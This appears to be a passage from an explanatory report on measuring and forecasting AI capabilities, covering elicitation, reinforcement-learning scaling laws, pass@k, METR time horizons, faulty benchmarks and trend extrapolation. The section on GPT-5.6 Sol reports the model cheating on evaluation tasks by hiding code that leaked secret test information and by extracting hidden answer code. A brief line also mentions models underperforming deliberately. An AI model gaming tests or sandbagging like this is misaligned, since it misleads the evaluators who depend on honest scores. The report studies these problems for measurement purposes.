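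Too much searching on the same questions creates a different error, which is to exaggerate the best score. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt would average 60% in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about five points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 69% on average, even though no prompt is better than the others. In practice the errors are usually correlated, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

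The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five questions, tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the total, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. In the example, the winning prompt's score would fall back to about 60% on fresh questions. This split is only a starting point, because a smaller share of a large benchmark can provide enough questions for tuning.

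### How much ability remains unelicited

Researchers disagree about how much more ability testers could bring out of a released model. Developers have strong commercial reasons to bring out what their models can do, and they know the models better than outsiders do. METR's experiment suggests that few easy gains remain once a developer has elicited a model's abilities well. METR later compared Claude Code and Codex with simpler harnesses and found no significant gain.

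The opposing case is that such results cover only the techniques people have tried. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers keep improving on earlier prompts, verifiers and agents, and that larger models often benefit more. They accept that some techniques, such as majority voting, may give only one-time gains. After the developer had finished its own post-training, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 5% to 71% on a class of memory errors, and GPT-6 Astra gained more than 35 points from context management. METR itself expected substantial room for improvement.

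Much of the disagreement arises because people are considering different tasks and different kinds of access. For everyday programming, which developers train for heavily, the evidence suggests that only small gains remain for an ordinary customer. The evidence that gains are small is much weaker for abilities that developers neglect or suppress, or for someone who has the weights and can afford extensive further training. A model may also underperform deliberately, and its score can then be low however carefully testers try to elicit its abilities.

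### Less training compute and a better model

New post-training techniques can also change the relationship between training compute and ability across a whole generation of models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was very likely the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, though OpenAI had not published the amounts. GPT-5 still did better than its predecessor on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

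Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New ways of training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods can match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. It illustrates the saving with these costs:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
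|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

A forecaster who looked only at the totals would expect the first model to be much better. The table also shows that recording the amount of post-training compute isn't enough, because both models received the same amount but were post-trained with different methods. The tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

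OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, training data and time than the company could spare under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale the new methods. It cites one estimate that the compute used for reasoning post-training grows tenfold every four months. If that compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and each further increase would then add a lot to the total budget.

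The comparison covers only the final training run of each model. Epoch AI believes that total development compute was probably higher for GPT-5, because OpenAI was spending more on experiments. It is also unclear how to count a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. If the large model's training compute counts towards the smaller model's total, that total may no longer look small.

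### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of progress, forecasters need to know how its results scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In their main experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each maths problem and was rewarded for correct answers. Training then made solutions like the correct ones more likely. The team measured progress by the share of correct answers on 1,000 similar problems excluded from the training data.

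They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning alone. R(C) is the pass rate on the 1,000 problems, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as C increases. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In a hypothetical run with R₀ = 30%, A = 61%, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, the pass rate is 45.5% after 2,000 GPU-hours and 59.2% after 8,000. Doubling the compute to 16,000 GPU-hours raises it only to 60.5%. A forecaster who extended the early gains in a straight line would greatly overestimate later pass rates.

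Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. That is an extrapolation by a factor of two in compute, compared with a factor of 1,000 for OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's programming results. Khatri and colleagues excluded about the first 1,500 GPU-hours from most fits because early results made the curve less stable.

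The constants apply to one model, one set of training data and one training recipe. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling A from 52% to 61%, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final recipe. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its early progress but raised its eventual ceiling, so a short experiment can favor a recipe that would do worse in a long one. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

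A law that accurately predicts the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems may still fail to predict scores on a different test. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Khatri and colleagues found some correlation between the two, but their law does not predict performance outside the training distribution.

Research on how model size and reinforcement learning interact is at an earlier stage. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), one of the few attempts at a general account, finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learn maths more efficiently, but that the advantage levels off. With equal compute, a 32-billion-parameter model at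 first did better than a 72-billion-parameter one because the smaller model could complete more training steps.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combines the Chinchilla formula with a scaling law for reinforcement learning to simulate different splits of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages come from formulas fitted to very small models, with total budgets of at most 10^21 FLOP, so they are weak evidence about the best split for frontier models.

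A forecaster who claims that "ten times the training compute will bring this skill" hasn't said whether the extra compute will go to a larger pre-training run, to more reinforcement learning on the same problems, or to both. If it all goes to reinforcement learning and the model already performs nearly as well as that training can make it, the tenfold increase may add almost nothing until the developer changes the model, the data or the training recipe.

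## Inference budgets, repeated attempts and scoring rules

A trained model's score in a given harness still depends on how many attempts testers allow, the inference budget for each attempt and what counts as a success. Different choices can produce very different scores for the same model, sometimes from the same runs.

### Repeated attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 20%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so its pass@5 is about 67%.

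Testers often estimate pass@k from more than k runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain none, which gives a pass@5 of 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler calculation would give 67%. That shortcut gives results that are too low on average, because the observed rate is itself uncertain.

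A benchmark score of 20% on single attempts does not determine pass@5. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, pass@5 is 67%. If it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others, pass@5 stays at 20%. Real models usually fall in between. All the runs share the same training, prompt and tools, so a model that lacks a necessary idea on one attempt will probably lack it on the next.

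METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, its pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, would be 97%. Because it apparently could not do a third of the tasks, the real figure is probably no more than about two thirds.

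Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer among the k attempts. Here is the chance that the final answer is right after five independent attempts at 20% each:

| How the final answer is chosen | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| A perfect checker picks a correct answer if there is one | 67% |
| The most common answer wins, and the wrong answers all differ (ties broken at random) | 34% |
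| Random choice | 20% |
| The most common answer wins, and the wrong answers are all the same | 6% |

A computer can check a formal proof, and an attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for such tasks, although failed break-ins may alert the defenders. Checking a medical diagnosis can take as much expertise as making one, so the 67% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds would badly mislead a patient. A business that needs the model to succeed every time should instead look at the chance that all five attempts succeed, which is only 0.03%.

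### Fixed budgets

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved maths problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom selected them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to judge which answer looks right.

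Epoch AI lets a model try each problem only once and stops the attempt after $300 or 72 working hours. Under these limits, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems (3%). Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the problems as solved, but that list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. It also separates solutions found in official benchmark runs from those found in Epoch AI's other attempts. "GPT-6 Astra solved two problems" is therefore a claim about the official runs and does not show how many problems the model could solve with more money, more attempts or a mathematician's help.

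A budget in dollars is useful to customers, but it ties the score to the provider's prices. If the provider halves its prices, the same model can produce twice as many tokens for $300 and may solve more problems. A token limit avoids this, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a related benchmark that uses a token limit. Models get four runs at each problem, with one million output tokens per run, and Epoch AI marks a problem as solved if its verifier accepts a solution. A model with an independent 20% chance of success per run would have a 59% chance over four runs, so the two benchmarks would score the same model very differently.

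The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If each attempt had been stopped after five hours, none would have succeeded.

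The score was 100%, but it would have been 0% if the institute had stopped every run after five hours, and about 50% with a 15-hour limit. The two lower figures hold only if the model would have worked the same way under a shorter limit, and a model told about the limit might work faster.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts also leave some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The older GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, but unfinished runs do not count, so this is a weaker result than solving every run it started. The institute describes its results as the models' minimum capabilities.

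A larger budget helps only if the model can use more than it already has. METR's fourfold increase in Claude Code's token budget barely changed the time horizon, and extra reasoning effort helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 much more in one harness than in the other. Testers can show whether a limit matters by publishing scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the budget is still limiting the model.

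### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon combines many runs on tasks of different lengths into one number. The version METR used through most of 2026 has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates for the rest.

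A model typically attempts each task six to eight times, up to a limit on tokens and time, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. METR gives a formula that is equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fitting program chooses h and b for each model. If t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

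Solving for t gives the time horizon at any probability p:

time horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For an 80% chance of success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours when b is 1 and about 71 minutes when b is 0.6. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply values close to the second case. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success may therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

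Both horizons depend on the same h and b, so they are not separate measurements. Better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because they make the whole curve less steep.

With b at 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

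### What a time horizon does not mean

One of the method's main authors wrote a note for METR to correct common misreadings of time horizons. A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human, not by how long a model can work on its own. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than that. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and someone may still have to write the instructions and check the results. The human times used to measure the horizon also come from people who were new to the task, and an employee who already knows the project would often be faster.

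Time horizons vary between fields. METR found fairly similar horizons for maths and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Most of METR's software tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, but in follow-up work models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The note's author did not know whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

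Data from inside AI companies support the warning about delegation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Across tasks of all lengths, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

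In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This is good evidence against using benchmark horizons as a guide to ordinary research work, but the ratios are less certain because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and extrapolated his benchmark estimates from a general capability index. The human times are also not equivalent, since Naam notes that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR used.

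### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three very different time horizons from one set of runs. The model often broke the rules of its tasks, and METR detected such cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

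| How METR treats the runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the testers drop them and 70% if they count as successes. On long tasks, differences like these can shift the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% by hundreds of hours.

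METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives a horizon within the range the tasks can measure, but the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The result also depends on how much of the cheating METR detected.

Dropping the runs in which the model cheated removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most useful for estimating a long time horizon. As a result, the confidence interval extends to more than a year of continuous time. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, because a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

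Counting the cheating as success credits the model with software work it did not do. The resulting horizon of 270 hours also comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, because no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours.

How often a model cheats may depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions. METR therefore drew on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. This evidence led METR to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research.

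### The March 2026 correction

Time horizons can also change when nobody disputes the runs. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised large values of b, a technique called *regularisation* that statisticians use to stop a fit from following random noise. The penalty made the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so METR had overestimated their horizons.

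The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate fell from 14 hours and 30 minutes to 11 hours and 59 minutes, although the model had failed no additional tasks.

METR then tried other defensible ways to analyse the same model's results:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
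| Treating every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the 50% horizon is shorter even though the model does better on short tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. If the model fails a few of them, the program fits those failures by making the whole curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point further out. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon to over two hours.

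Human task times are uncertain because METR has few measurements for each task and relies on estimates for many of the longest. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. METR has probably overestimated the times for the longest tasks most, which would make the horizons of the best models too long. The size of the adjustment needed to correct this is very uncertain, because METR had to extrapolate from experiments in which it added more errors.

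The gap between public and private tasks came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 generally does well. METR thinks the gap mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result. It could also suggest that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

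*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model, and all five estimates fall within it. The choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty, and that uncertainty grows as models solve more of the suite. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. Subtracting GPT-5.6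 Sol's 11.3 hours from that figure would not measure progress, because the two estimates use different sets of tasks.

The update also included tasks that no program could grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on automatically graded tasks cannot reveal such weaknesses.

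### Faulty tasks and revised benchmarks

A benchmark can mark a correct answer as wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

If the tests on those 82 problems rejected every solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. A higher score is possible because faulty tests may still accept some correct solutions, but a model may earn it by guessing requirements missing from the task description or by having memorised the expected solution. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

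The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failure. Defects also matter more as models improve. Most failures are probably genuine when a model solves only 30% of a benchmark, but when it solves 80%, defects in the benchmark may cause a large share of the remaining failures. Readers may then mistake a plateau in the scores for a limit of the models.

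Correcting a benchmark can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose an old model solved 24 of 50 problems, a score of 48%. The testers later discover that ten of the problems had wrong answer keys and that the old model failed all ten. They remove these problems and test a new model on the other 40. It solves 25, or 62.5%. The published scores differ by 14.5 points, but the old model would have scored 60% on the corrected set, so the gain on the same problems is 2.5 points.

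In June 2026, Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath benchmark to address errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest section, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025 and now has 43. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the best score at launch was about 5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Most of a rise that large must come from progress in the models. But if two models score a few points apart, and one was tested before the correction and the other after it, the changed problems could account for the entire difference.

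Testers can fix such comparisons by rerunning the old models or by rescoring their saved answers on the remaining problems. METR did something similar in January 2026, when it released a larger task suite and updated its estimates for many earlier models. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the new suite added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but METR reported a slightly different trend in the growth of time horizons.

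Unsolved problems protect a benchmark from memorised answers only until someone solves them. As of 29 October 2026, every model Epoch AI had tested on the Erdős problems had a published training cutoff no later than June, before any of the 17 solutions appeared. Later models' training data may include those solutions. To keep their scores comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, Epoch AI will have to report results separately for the problems that were still unsolved at each model's training cutoff.

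## Conditional forecasts and trend extrapolation

A forecast that extends a trend depends on every factor that produced the trend, whether or not the forecaster measured it. An unmeasured factor often grows steadily alongside the measured one, so the trend can fit the past data well even with that factor left out.

Suppose a benchmark score S depends on two things:

S = a + m₁x + m₂z

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it rises by 1 with every tenfold increase, and z measures post-training in some convenient unit. A forecaster who leaves out z and fits a straight line to x alone will get

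fitted slope = m₁ + m₂δ

where δ is the average rise in z when x rises by 1. The surplus m₂δ is the *omitted-variable bias*. It disappears only if post-training has no effect on the score or does not change with compute.

In an invented series of models, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and a unit of post-training adds 8. Each year x grows by 0.7 (about five times the compute) and z by 0.5. Then δ is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and the fitted slope is 10 + 8 × 0.71 = 15.7 points per tenfold increase. The line fits the first three scores perfectly. After year 2, compute keeps growing but post-training stalls:

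| Year | Actual score | Prediction from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 59 | 63 |
| 4 | 66 | 74 |

If post-training had kept growing, the predictions for years 3 and 4 would have been right. So the slope of 15.7 fairly describes what happens when compute grows tenfold and post-training grows with it as before, but it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of compute alone.

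Measuring post-training would not have helped this forecaster much. The two inputs grew in lockstep, so slopes of 10 and 8 fit the first three scores exactly as well as slopes of 15.7 and 0. Their effects can be separated only with a case where the inputs don't grow together, such as GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than its predecessor but still did better on many tasks.

### Release date as a predictor

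Many forecasters avoid the problem of choosing inputs by plotting scores against release date. In the invented series, the score rises 11 points a year, which a forecaster can see without knowing anything about compute or post-training. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They see no inherent reason why the date should affect performance, but suggest that it works as a combined measure of better algorithms and growing training compute.

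A model's release date is also a proxy for better harnesses, larger inference budgets and more effort by testers. This is convenient because companies publish release dates and often keep the rest secret. But a forecast based on dates assumes that the combined effect of all these factors will keep growing at the same pace as before. If one of them speeds up or runs out, we can't tell which one from the dates alone.

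METR's time horizons are the best-known trend of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced them, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up in 2024. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it recalculated the doubling times:

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
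| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

The 2019 figure for the new tasks uses old estimates for the three earliest models, which METR did not retest. The new tasks made the recent trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

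The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. A forecaster who says only that "time horizons are growing exponentially" could mean 3.6-fold or 17-fold growth a year, both from the same chart. The March 2026 correction makes much less difference, even though it affected recent models more than earlier ones (METR, 2026). If the full 20% cut applied to the last model in a two-year trend, a doubling time of 89 days between the end points would become about 93 days.

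The trend depends on test conditions that a model's release date doesn't show. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 and similar models had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes in this setting, and the horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The study used 43 benchmarks from many fields, so the difference between its trend and METR's does not measure how much written reasoning contributes. Still, a model's horizon without written reasoning is clearly a poor guide to its horizon with it, and vice versa.

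### Will the faster doubling last?

Before 2024, training compute and time horizons both grew by a factor of three to four a year, so a forecaster could easily have attributed all the growth in time horizons to compute. Time horizons then began to grow faster, without a matching acceleration in compute costs. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that this faster growth will end in 2026 or 2027.

The post attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning. Developers could scale it up very quickly while it took only a small share of their compute, but that pace cannot continue once the share is large. In the invented series, post-training stalls at this point. The post also mentions that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks larger inference budgets have been the main driver, which would also imply a return to slower growth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes Ord's analysis.

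The stakes are large because doubling times compound. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025 by METR's January estimate. Three simple assumptions lead to very different horizons at the end of 2027:

| Assumption | Time horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 63 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months until the end of 2026, then every 7 | 230 hours |
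| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 750 hours |

Commenters on the post thought growth in the 80% time horizon was already slowing, and METR's figures at the time gave them some support. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 80% horizon rose from 24 to 70 minutes, doubling about every six months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every four months. But Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. From o3 to that model, the 80% horizon also doubled about every four months.

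A single new model therefore removed the apparent slowdown. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods. The chart's confidence intervals overlap even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart and clearly differed in ability. The spring 2026 results show no sign of a slowdown, but they cannot rule one out because METR's tasks were not reliable above 16 hours.

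The formula also limits what the trend can predict. METR fits an exponential curve because it has matched the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR had seen no evidence of slowing. An S-shaped curve would allow for a slowdown, but its early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That is a sound reason to describe past growth with an exponential, but it doesn't independently support the forecast that growth will continue, because an exponential curve can never level off.

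### A forecast at two levels of elicitation

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published a forecast for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified for programming, Cybench for cybersecurity, and RE-Bench for machine-learning research. They compared six methods of predicting the *frontier*, the score of the best model available at a given time.

Two methods predict the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date by fitting an S-shaped curve. The other four use an intermediate measure of general ability. This measure is either PC-1, the leading factor behind a model's scores on many benchmarks, or the *Elo* rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. These four methods first fit a straight line to predict the intermediate measure from compute or date, using only frontier models. They then fit an S-shaped curve to predict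 the benchmark score from that measure, using all models.

Pimpale and colleagues *backtested* the methods, which means fitting them to older models and checking their predictions for newer ones. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group from the groups before it. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) for frontier models on six question-and-answer benchmarks, in percentage points:

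| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did best when combined with PC-1 or Elo. But in a separate test on all 38 models, compute predicted scores better than release date did. That makes sense because developers release small and large models in the same month, and only the best models of each period follow the frontier's trend.

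PC-1 requires scores on a common set of benchmarks, which many leading models lacked. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from the date and then benchmark scores from Elo. Its backtests were a limited guide to the real forecast because some covered only two months, while the forecast extended almost a year ahead, and none of the six benchmarks tested agents.

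The forecast for the agent benchmarks had to specify how the models' capabilities were elicited. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each attempt could use up to 50 messages and two million tokens, and the scaffold deleted the oldest messages when the context was full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

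They made two forecasts because a single trend line through both kinds of result would have mixed progress in models with progress in scaffolds. The low-elicitation forecast uses only results from the simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast adds results from public leaderboards, where nearly every entry used a different scaffold. It is closer to what the best systems can do, but it also reflects any improvement in scaffolds among the leaderboard entries.

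By this method, agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. The choice of elicitation level moves the forecast by nearly two years, so a summary of the paper that omits it could faithfully give either 2026 or 2028.

The forecast explicitly excludes advances in inference compute. OpenAI had introduced o1, its first reasoning model, only months earlier, and nearly all the data came from models without reasoning training. Pimpale and colleagues therefore warned that progress might be faster than they predicted. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that some of them thought the estimates were too conservative, and that the high-elicitation data included one o1-based scaffold.

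### How the forecast turned out

Epoch AI collected the results at the end of 2025 for its review of a survey in which 421 people had forecast the same benchmarks. The survey was the work of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The table sets both sets of forecasts beside the best reported results:

| | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best reported result, end of 2025 |
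|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks |

The best reported results match the high-elicitation forecasts fairly well. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 6 points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtests. On Cybench, it was 16 points too low.

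Only the Cybench forecast erred in the direction the stated exclusion suggested. Reasoning models led both benchmarks, yet the programming forecast was too high. Part of the reason may be that its fitted curve had a ceiling of 100%, although some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so the forecast could only be right if a single system did as well as all of them combined.

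Pimpale and colleagues noticed that the low and high forecasts for Cybench were close together, probably because few people had tried hard to elicit good results. "High elicitation" meant the best that anyone had achieved by early 2025. If developers later put more work into cybersecurity, their results reflected more effort than "high elicitation" had meant in the forecast. The available results do not show how much of the 16-point error came from the extra work and how much from better reasoning.

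The best reported results are not a valid test of the low-elicitation forecasts. *AI in 2025* reports 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench, 20 percentage points above the forecast of 54%. This suggests that the forecast was too low, but a proper test would run those models in the original scaffold, with its limits of 50 messages and two million tokens. The code is public, so anyone can still run this test on any model that remains available.

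The RE-Bench comparison has a similar problem. The forecast of 0.73 used data that METR had collected without much elicitation. The score of 1.13 came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro that omitted two of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Their forecast is hard to prove wrong because the interval spans almost eight years and includes the last months of 2025.

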